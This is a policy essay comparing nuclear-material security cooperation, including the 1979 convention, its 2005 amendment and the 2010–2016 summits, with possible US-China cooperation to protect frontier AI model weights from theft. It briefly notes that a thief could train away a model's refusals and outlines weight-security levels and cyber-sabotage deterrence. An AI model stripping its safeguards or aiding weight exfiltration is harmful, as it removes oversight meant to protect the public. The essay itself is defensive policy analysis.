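# Nuclear Security Cooperation as a Model for Protecting AI Model Weights Jointly

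## Nuclear security, model weights and joint protection

Nuclear security is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and smuggling of nuclear material. Governments that distrust one another have cooperated on it for decades because a bomb made from stolen uranium could be detonated far from where the uranium was stolen. This cooperation peaked between 2010 and 2016, when more than fifty states, including the United States, Russia and China, took part in four summits and a strengthened treaty came into force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body that issues guidance on nuclear security and advises states, did much of the technical work.

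AI companies now hold the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and thieves may want these too. Could rivals, above all the United States and China, work together in a similar way to protect weights from theft by non-state actors such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs and lone insiders? That depends on what weights are, what the nuclear arrangements did, and how capable a thief each side has in mind.

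### What a thief gets with the weights

A large language model is a very long calculation. The program breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, on an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights.

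In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued for guarding the file of a model's weights above all else. For a frontier model, this file runs to terabytes and is expensive to make but cheap to copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, to run it. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. It considered the architecture a weak barrier, because an engineer can memorise it and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

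The half-cent figure probably understates the thief's costs a little, because he needs enough linked chips to hold a file of that size in memory before he can generate any text. A criminal group could rent them, but a hobbyist might struggle to.

Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once a model's weights are stolen. Customers who use a model through the developer's service never have access to the weights, and the developer can log their requests, filter the answers and close their accounts. A thief can run the model without any of these controls. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights, but a thief could undo it by training the model further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. The *International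 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A developer also cannot take back a leaked copy of its model's weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

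*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares model weights with another target for theft, the techniques and know-how used to build models. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. It seems to follow that a terrorist group could do little with a stolen technique and a good deal with a finished model, while a rival state would want both.

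### Nuclear security and its neighbours

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear explosion, and consists chiefly of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as HEU. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and chemical plants then separate it. Both routes need large industrial plants, which no terrorist group has ever had. A group that steals the finished material therefore skips the hardest step, much as someone who steals model weights skips the training run. This parallel is an inference from RAND's reasoning about what a thief still lacks.

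People often confuse nuclear security with three related fields. Nuclear safety concerns accidents, such as the one at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Safeguards are checks by IAEA inspectors that a state is not diverting material from civil use to weapons, so the suspect is the government that owns the material. Arms control limits the weapons that states already have, as when Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missiles and warheads.

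Nuclear security means protecting material from people with no right to it, such as burglars, smugglers and guards who take bribes, and the owner does the protecting. A state can therefore promise better nuclear security without admitting to a secret weapons programme or giving up any warheads, which must be part of why states that agreed on little else could agree on this. Nuclear security still serves non-proliferation, the aim of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to those who lack it.

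Nuclear safety and nuclear security overlap in places. A bomb at a reactor could release the same radiation as an accident. The overlap was on the agenda of the second Nuclear Security Summit, a year after Fukushima, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

### The nuclear arrangements, 1979 to 2016

The oldest piece is the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. According to *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its Amendment*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), states mainly wanted to cooperate on protecting material in international transport. *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (A/CPPNM)* (2022), a fact sheet from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that parties must guard civilian nuclear material while it crosses borders, make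 its theft a crime, and help one another when somebody steals it or credibly threatens to. The duty to guard did not cover material in domestic storage.

In 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Congress approved funding to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Through this programme, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States spent years paying for better protection at its former enemy's sites.

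In 2005 the parties to the Convention amended it to require each state to also protect civilian nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, as well as nuclear facilities. Each state must have laws and a competent authority for this purpose, and must treat smuggling and the sabotage of facilities as crimes. The amendment could not take effect until two thirds of the parties had ratified it, which took more than ten years.

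The summits helped speed up the slow ratification. In April 2009 President Barack Obama pledged to secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years, and in April 2010 he hosted 47 national delegations in Washington, 38 of them led by a head of state or government. Fifty-three states met in Seoul in March 2012 and again in The Hague in March 2014. The last summit, in Washington, ran from 31 March to 1 April 2016, and Russia stayed away. All four summits dealt with how to keep civilian-held weapons-usable material from non-state actors. Each ended with a communiqué that all participants accepted. Individual states also made voluntary pledges, and from 2012 groups of states did too. The amended Convention entered into force on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

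### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

States that protect nuclear sites usually write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. RAND did something comparable for model weights in a 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

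This produced two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank defences by the attacks they should stop. The OC classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a strong hacker group counts as a weak attacker when it launches untargeted attacks.

| Class of attack | Rough upper size of the operation | Typical actors | Matching security level |
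|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000, own attack tools | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3, organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
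| OC4, routine state operations | 100 people of varied skills, a year, $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of targets | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

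RAND describes the first four security levels as "likely" to hold, but says only that the fifth, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to. It judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 relies mostly on ordinary commercial security products, and SL2 confines the weights to servers. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and the developer runs a programme against disloyal insiders. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, which slow theft because weight files are large. At an illustrative one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out. SL5 puts stored weights on a completely isolated network and allows nobody near them unsupervised. SL3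 has two independent security layers, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight.

The scale is fairly trustworthy at the bottom, where the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered the levels as a tool for calibration, not as a compliance standard, and warned that the feasibility of particular attacks could change a good deal over time. It may be changing already. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups now use AI tools in cyberattacks, so ten professionals with a million dollars may be able to do more than they could in 2024.

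Later work still uses the vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply both scales to algorithmic know-how. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the term SL5 and the thousand-person attacker from RAND and turns the top level into draft engineering requirements. The group behind it, a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

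For joint protection, the important boundary is between SL3 and SL4. RAND places terrorists, gangs and disloyal employees in OC3, and the operations of leading state services begin at OC4. Two rivals that both reached SL3 would shut out most non-state thieves but remain vulnerable to each other's intelligence services. They could therefore cooperate at that level without giving up spying on each other.

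### A race or a shared duty

Much of the writing on weight security focuses on theft by rival states. *AI Security Priorities* argues that an adversary who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen race dynamics. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced systems or to stop rivals from having them. If theft by rivals were the whole problem, each government would help its own companies protect their weights, keep its methods secret from the other side, and quietly welcome any weakness in the other's defences that its own spies might exploit.

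At the 2012 Seoul summit, the participating states reaffirmed that each has a fundamental responsibility to secure all its nuclear material. They also treated one another's security as a shared concern, because material stolen in one country could end up in a bomb in another. The same reasoning would apply to model weights. Criminals could use a model stolen from a Chinese company to attack American hospitals, or one stolen from an American company to attack Chinese hospitals. Each rival would therefore owe the other adequate security, since weak security in either country endangers both.

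A company can act on both ideas at once, up to a point, because many of the controls that stop burglars also slow down spies. The two ideas conflict over disclosure. A government in a race does not describe its security measures, but any government that depends on those measures wants some evidence that they work. States faced the same problem with uranium. At The Hague in 2014, they settled for a list of voluntary measures that a state could use to show that its security was effective while protecting sensitive information.

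The second kind of arrangement for weights would have to begin with agreement on the threat. The United States and China, whose governments held talks on AI in 2026, would both have to accept that theft by non-state actors endangers them. They would then need to make commitments, for which the four summits are the obvious precedent. Before borrowing more from nuclear security, the arrangement's designers would need to know where the comparison fails. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, the amended Convention does not cover military material, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An arrangement that accounts for these differences would need a common standard that each state applies at home, fewer copies of the weights in fewer places, a way for one rival to help the other with security, and a way to check the results without exposing the weights.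 It would also need plans for responding to thefts that still happen and for years when relations are bad, as they were by the time Russia skipped the last summit.

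## Agreeing on a threat that rivals share

The states that met in Washington in April 2010 disagreed about most nuclear questions. Some had weapons that others wanted gone, and several states without weapons suspected that any new rule would end up limiting their reactors. The communiqué avoided these disputes by naming a single danger, nuclear terrorism. It called for keeping nuclear material from terrorists, criminals and other unauthorised actors, and no government present considered itself one of these. It also said that better security would not infringe on any state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, which addressed the concern about reactors.

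The American hosts chose their guests with the same care, leaving out Iran and North Korea because their programmes would have turned the talks towards what governments do with their own material. Even with the threat defined narrowly, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cancelled his trip days beforehand and sent a deputy, because Israeli officials expected Egypt and Turkey to bring up Israel's undeclared arsenal.

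Nuclear material stolen in one country can threaten all the others. Highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, so a smuggler with a few kilograms and some lead shielding has a fair chance of getting it across several borders. Every country is therefore at risk from the worst-guarded site in the world, and there are many sites. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the world's stock at hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries. Even unlikely targets had reason to worry, as Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, warned in 2005 that a nuclear attack anywhere would stagger the world economy and push tens of millions of people into poverty. Nuclear-armed rivals had another reason, because a country hit by an untraceable bomb might blame the wrong government.

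### Stolen uranium and the people who tried to sell it

The most alarming break-in took place in November 2007 at Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research centre that stored hundreds of kilograms of HEU from the country's abandoned weapons programme. Four armed men got through the electrified fence at night, spent about 45 minutes inside, and shot and wounded an officer in the emergency control centre. A second group attacked from another side of the site and fled when a guard fired at them. The men never reached the uranium. South African officials treated the case as a burglary, and no court convicted anyone. The break-in showed that armed outsiders could beat the defences of a site holding bomb material, but nobody has shown that these men wanted the uranium, for terrorism or any other purpose.

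Georgia and Moldova provided the opposite kind of evidence. Authorities there seized real uranium, but there was no known break-in. Georgian authorities caught a courier with about 170 grams of HEU at the Armenian border in 2003, a Russian trader with about 80 grams in Tbilisi in 2006, and two Armenians with 18 grams in March 2010, weeks before the Washington summit. The two Armenians had got theirs from the courier caught in 2003. In Moldova in 2011, police seized about four grams from a group whose members claimed they could supply kilograms.

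These cases show that weapons-usable material had left its owners' control and that people were offering it for sale. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard scholar, notes that almost none of the seized material had been missed before police found it. But the four seizures total roughly 270 grams, about a hundredth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its rule of thumb for one bomb. The buyers in Tbilisi and Chisinau were undercover officers, so the stings are better evidence of supply than of demand. The better evidence of demand is that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both looked for nuclear material in the 1990s, though no public case connects a terrorist buyer to a seller who had enough for a bomb.

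The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database has counted incidents since 1993, based on states' reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has slipped out of regulatory control. The total reached 4,626 by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium. Many of the others involved radioactive sources from factories or hospitals that had been lost, dumped or shipped by mistake. The IAEA judged 359 incidents, nearly 8%, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, and could not tell for another 24%.

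Thefts are a smaller group still. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts over the whole period, most of them during transport. For material that could go into a weapon, Physics Today reports that most seizures involved grams and that the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). A Japanese summary of the same data, JAEA's *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*, adds that none of those three involved HEU or plutonium and that the authorities recovered everything.

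The database contains only incidents that states noticed and chose to report, and the IAEA says that nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The agency describes most traffickers as opportunists without much skill or money, though a few in the past decade looked better organised. Incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term, which could mean that security has improved or that smugglers no longer get caught. Governments cooperated without resolving that question. They agreed that material did get out, and that even one trafficker succeeding would be intolerable for all of them.

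### What thieves have taken from AI companies

A criminal or terrorist group with stolen weights would probably want help with hacking or weapons, and people already seek both from models through ordinary accounts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in 2026 that users had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them. It could not do the same to someone with a stolen copy.

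The hacking worry became concrete in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software and banks rushed to patch their systems. Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would exploit Mythos to disrupt markets. The US Treasury worked with the country's 11 largest banks on the repairs. A gang using the same model could look for the same kinds of flaws in Chinese banks' software.

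However, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, by such a gang or anyone else, as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted were different, because in both the developer had given copies to outsiders and one of them passed the files on.

Criminals have been stealing access to AI models and computing power. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes a fast-growing trade in access. Researchers in Google's threat intelligence group found sellers on underground markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some guaranteed a free replacement for any account the company closed. Other groups broke into businesses' cloud servers and ran their own models there at the victims' expense. John Hultquist,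 the Google group's chief analyst, linked one such case to a Chinese espionage group.

This trade may explain why nobody has seen a theft of frontier model weights, since a criminal who can rent a model's answers for a few dollars has little reason to attempt something much harder. But it also shows that criminals value these models and can find hardware to run them on, which removes one of the obstacles that RAND thought a weight thief would face. Criminal demand for the models is better documented than it ever was for uranium.

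The people who made the case for nuclear security had physical samples and an international count of incidents. Nobody keeps such a count for model weights. A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The closest thing to a joint assessment is the report by Bengio and colleagues. Its advisory panel includes a nominee from China, but the United States is not among the countries listed as nominating members.

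### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something close to joint protection of weights during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He told CNBC on 14 May that the United States and China would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. Lawder's account of the same interview describes the two delegations setting up a protocol to keep such actors from *exploiting* the models. Keeping nonstate actors from getting hold of a model means guarding its weights, whereas keeping them from exploiting it could mean no more than screening customers.

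Bessent also undercut the idea of a common danger by saying that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI. He planned to write American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the United States was offering terms to a country that was behind.

Senators disagreed about the plan, but not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, reasoning that both countries would face threats. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve China stealing intellectual property. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern, since it refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York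 Times report that Semafor noted.

The subject came up again in September, with a longer list of dangers. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press article, quoted Bessent as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. The next day Bessent announced a regular dialogue. He said the two sides would define protocols for critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

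None of that appears in the written outcomes. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two commitments but calls the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". Neither AI passage mentions non-state actors, theft or weights. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote for Axios that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would report.

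The two governments can put a non-state threat in writing when they want to. Xinhua's list does not mention thieves of model weights, but the entry just before AI records that the two countries' police and drug agencies had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and their ingredients and arrested dozens of suspects.

The leaders' remarks that week were vaguer. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping the technology under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit* reports that Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, and should work together to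 prevent its misuse and abuse. "Misuse and abuse" could cover a criminal's use of a stolen model, but it could also cover American military uses of AI. "Rather than guard against each other" reads like a complaint about American restrictions on chip sales.

China has been more specific at home. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American officials express a very similar fear. Each government has described the danger separately, but they still lack a statement of it that both have signed.

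The November talks did not produce an agreement on a shared threat. Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and exchange good practice on testing models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. That account does not include keeping models from non-state actors, his theme in May, among the aims.

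Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese readout also had both sides pledging more cooperation on AI, but neither announced a major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks.

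In the same interview, Bessent described a threat that the two sides do not share. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In May he had publicly described the danger as outsiders who might take either country's models, but by November he described it as the models China makes. The written commitment covers a dialogue and an incident channel. It does not cover protecting weights from theft, which an official has only mentioned in a remark.

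### Deterring rivals and denying everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that rivals can agree that thieves are a shared threat without first trusting each other. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper pairs deterrence between states with non-proliferation aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, and adds a third part on national competitiveness.

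The deterrence half is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this and so holds back. The non-proliferation half draws on controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, developers would protect weights from rogue actors, and models would have safeguards against misuse by their users.

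This is appealing for joint protection because each half concerns a different adversary. A government can prepare to sabotage a rival's largest training run and still want that rival to keep terrorists out of its servers. American payments for security at former Soviet nuclear sites offer some support for this, since the United States and Russia both kept their nuclear missiles throughout.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, have doubted that states could see a rival's AI progress clearly enough, or sabotage it reliably enough, for deterrence to work. Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with protecting model weights. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which never required Russia to break into American storage vaults, it requires each side to keep a way into the other's AI facilities, and a weight thief could use the same way in. A company that found an intruder in its network would struggle to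 tell a state saboteur from a criminal gang. Securing weights only to SL3 would be a rough compromise, but it is not part of the strategy, and neither government has proposed it.

### Would each side lose if the other were robbed?

Rivals can test whether they share a threat by asking whether each side would be worse off if somebody robbed the other, and whether each side believes that the other thinks so.

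The United States and Russia both stood to lose if fissile material was stolen. Uranium stolen in Russia would not have helped the United States and might have been used to destroy an American city. It took longer for each government to believe that the other feared theft too. American spending on security at Russian sites helped, because it was hard to explain unless Washington really feared theft there. Moscow showed some fear of its own by letting the Americans in.

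It is harder to tell whether rival countries would both lose from a theft of model weights than from a theft of nuclear material. Attacks with a stolen model could hurt both countries, and a model that helped someone start an epidemic would threaten everyone. But a gang that steals an American model can also publish it or sell a copy in China, giving Chinese companies a model they have spent years trying to match. American companies could likewise gain from a stolen Chinese model, though less so while American models lead. Whether a rival loses more than it gains depends on what the stolen model can do. The rival might come out ahead if the model mostly writes good software, but it is hard to see how anyone would if the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

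The two governments would therefore do better to define the threat by what a model can do than to promise protection for all weights. They could agree on a short list of abilities that both consider dangerous in a criminal's hands, and cover only the models that have them. This would leave out models whose theft one side might secretly welcome.

In 2026, the weaker part is each government's belief that the other's concern is sincere. Blumenthal expects China to use the talks for theft. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because it was behind. Someone who holds that view will see Chinese concern about terrorists as a bargaining position. Chinese officials have grounds to see American concern the same way, because Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government has yet spent money or given up an advantage in a way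 that would be hard to explain unless it feared thieves in the other's data centres.

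## Securing commitments: the Nuclear Security Summits

At the 2010 Washington summit, the American hosts wanted every leader to show that they took nuclear theft seriously by acting against it at home and telling the others. Every delegation had to accept the communiqué, so it committed them to little. Each country could also bring a "house gift", a specific step that it would take or had recently taken. Ukraine promised to give up all its HEU before the next summit, and did. Norway pledged $3.3 million to the IAEA's nuclear security fund. These pledges had no legal force, so no parliament had to ratify them and no other state could block them.

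### Leaders, deadlines and gifts

Nobody could enforce the summit pledges, so the organisers relied on embarrassment to keep countries from forgetting them. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) explains that a head of government or senior official announced each pledge in front of peers and reporters, and the others expected to hear about it at the next summit two years later. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, called them "an action forcing event" because leaders wanted achievements to display.

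Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, adds less high-minded reasons. Tobey, a former senior official in the US nuclear weapons agency, points to Obama's popularity. Between 2008 and 2009, confidence in the American president rose by an average of 38 points across 24 countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center. Foreign leaders wanted to be seen with him and were happy to discuss nuclear security in return. Preparing leaders for the summits also educated their governments, because ministers had to learn about subjects such as uranium storage before their presidents could be briefed.

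Tobey thinks the subject of the summits made commitments easier to secure. A country that guards its uranium better is somewhat safer even if nobody else follows, and it gives up very little by going first. A country that cuts its weapons or carbon emissions alone can end up weaker or poorer than its rivals.

Model weights probably fall in between. Strict controls slow the engineers who work with a model every day, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. A government could impose the same controls on all its companies, but they would still worry about competitors abroad. Promises about weights would therefore be easier to make jointly.

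States began making joint commitments, called "gift baskets", at the 2012 nuclear summit in Seoul. Any participant could draft one and seek co-signers. There were no rules about its content, and no participant could veto it. Some were small, such as the plan by Canada, Mexico and the United States to convert one Mexican reactor, while others had more than thirty signatories. States offered 13 baskets in 2012 and 14 in 2014. Counts for 2016 range from 13 in Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) to 21 in the Arms Control Association's overview.

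The most ambitious basket, from The Hague in 2014, was called Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation. Its 35 signatories promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's otherwise optional security recommendations, assess themselves, accept reviews by foreign experts, and make sure that security staff were "demonstrably competent". That October the IAEA circulated the text as an official document, which let any state join, including those that had never been to a summit. China had not signed any baskets by early 2016, according to Cann and colleagues, but it joined this one at the final summit, along with India.

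States were more reluctant to report on themselves. They rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit, and some resisted having to account for voluntary pledges at all. More than 90% nevertheless submitted a progress report in 2012 and again in 2014, though each state chose what to include. In 2016, when the summits ended, 17 states endorsed a template that would have made the reports easier to compare.

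### How many promises were there?

*The Nuclear Security Summits*, a 2016 White House fact sheet, counts over 260 national commitments from the first three summits, more than three quarters of them implemented, and nearly 90 new ones from the fourth, or about 350 in all. *The Nuclear Security Summits* by Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018) counts more than 935, or about 18 for each of the 53 countries.

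The gap comes mostly from what each side counted. The White House counted national commitments made at the summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues worked mainly from the progress reports, added statements that states had made at IAEA meetings, and invited embassies to suggest more. Their lists therefore include activities that leaders had not necessarily promised, such as Argentina's hosting of a planning meeting for the Seoul summit. The lists also record every gift basket that a country joined, so if the total includes those entries, a basket with 35 signatories counts 35 times.

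The same 2018 study also reports more than 70 national commitments at one summit and more than 100 at each of the other three, a total of roughly 370, which is close to the White House's number. The study's press release, the Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, describes the 935 as "actions", which seems the better word.

Sources disagree on how many commitments countries made at the first summit. The Nuclear Security Summit website lists over 70 from 32 countries, the Arms Control Association counts 67 from 30, and Cann and colleagues count 60. Estimates of the share of commitments that states had kept by the Seoul summit range from about 80% to more than 90%.

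Those rates look less impressive because the White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) includes work that countries had finished before the summit, which raises the completion rate. Chile had removed all its HEU in March, a month before the summit. Egypt had passed its nuclear law that same month, and Georgia had signed its treaty document five days before the leaders met.

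### What the summits caused

Some of this work would have happened anyway. Tobey, who broadly admires the summits, writes that many projects were already under way in 2010 and lacked only a final approval, usually for bureaucratic reasons, and the deadlines got them approved. A 2010 essay on the website New Paradigms Forum objected that the world already had plenty of agreed plans. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the American and Russian presidents launched in 2006, had 77 member countries before the first summit opened.

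Tobey reports that conversions of research reactors from HEU to safer fuel even slowed, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the following five. This is weak evidence against the summits, because more reactors closed in the later period and some of those that remained were technically harder to convert.

The amended Convention is a better test because states that never attended a summit could also ratify it. Eighteen of the 53 summit countries had ratified it before April 2010. Figures in the 2018 study indicate that 30 of the remaining 35 did so by mid-2018, compared with 52 of the roughly 120 other countries that had not ratified before April 2010. However, the American hosts had invited countries with more nuclear material and more at stake, which might have ratified sooner anyway.

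Ratification was also slow despite the summits. The Seoul communiqué set a goal of bringing the amendment into force by 2014, but that did not happen until 2016. The United States was among the slow countries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, complained that the United States had failed to keep its 2010 and 2012 pledges to ratify the amendment and a treaty on nuclear terrorism. The United States ratified both in 2015.

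The White House claims only that the progress would "almost certainly not all have transpired" without the pressure of a summit, and the evidence supports that. The summits seem to have brought a lot of work forward by a few years and to have caused a smaller amount that would not otherwise have happened.

A summit on model weights would have fewer existing projects to speed up. By 2010 the United States had spent almost two decades paying for locks, fences and reactor conversions, and officials in many countries had half-finished projects awaiting approval. For weights, there are RAND's security levels and some draft engineering requirements, but few government programmes that a leader could finish in time for a summit, so the first house gifts would have to be small or new.

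### Self-reporting, the guest list and the end of the summits

Nobody verified whether states had kept their promises. Researchers at non-governmental groups compared successive progress reports, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues did not try to establish how far states had carried out the gift baskets they signed. Pledges to ship uranium abroad were easier to confirm than pledges to improve training, because the receiving country knew when the uranium had arrived, while outsiders mostly had to take a country's word about its training.

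The guest list caused a different problem. American officials first wanted about 20 countries but ended up with more than twice as many. According to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, this satisfied few people, because the group was too large for a real discussion but still left out countries that wanted to come, such as Bulgaria. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, recorded that Iran announced beforehand that uninvited states would not consider themselves bound by the summit, and that it called its own conference for the same week, which China agreed to attend.

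The resentment lasted. When ministers met at the IAEA in December 2016 to continue the work, states that had missed the summits refused to build on them. CSIS reports that diplomats from summit countries learned to avoid mentioning the summits in later proposals.

A narrow guest list is easier to justify for a summit on model weights than for one on nuclear security, because very few countries have companies that train frontier models. Invitations could depend on a test that anyone can apply, such as whether a company in the country holds weights above an agreed level of capability. The United States and China would both qualify, and a country that met the test later would know it was entitled to join.

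Attention was fading before the last summit. Werner Bauwens, who prepared all four meetings for Belgium, each under a different Belgian leader, compared the mood to that of tourists who had already seen the sights. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) found that improvements had slowed over the previous two years. Russia did not attend the final meeting, and several nuclear-armed states would not sign even a modest statement on military material.

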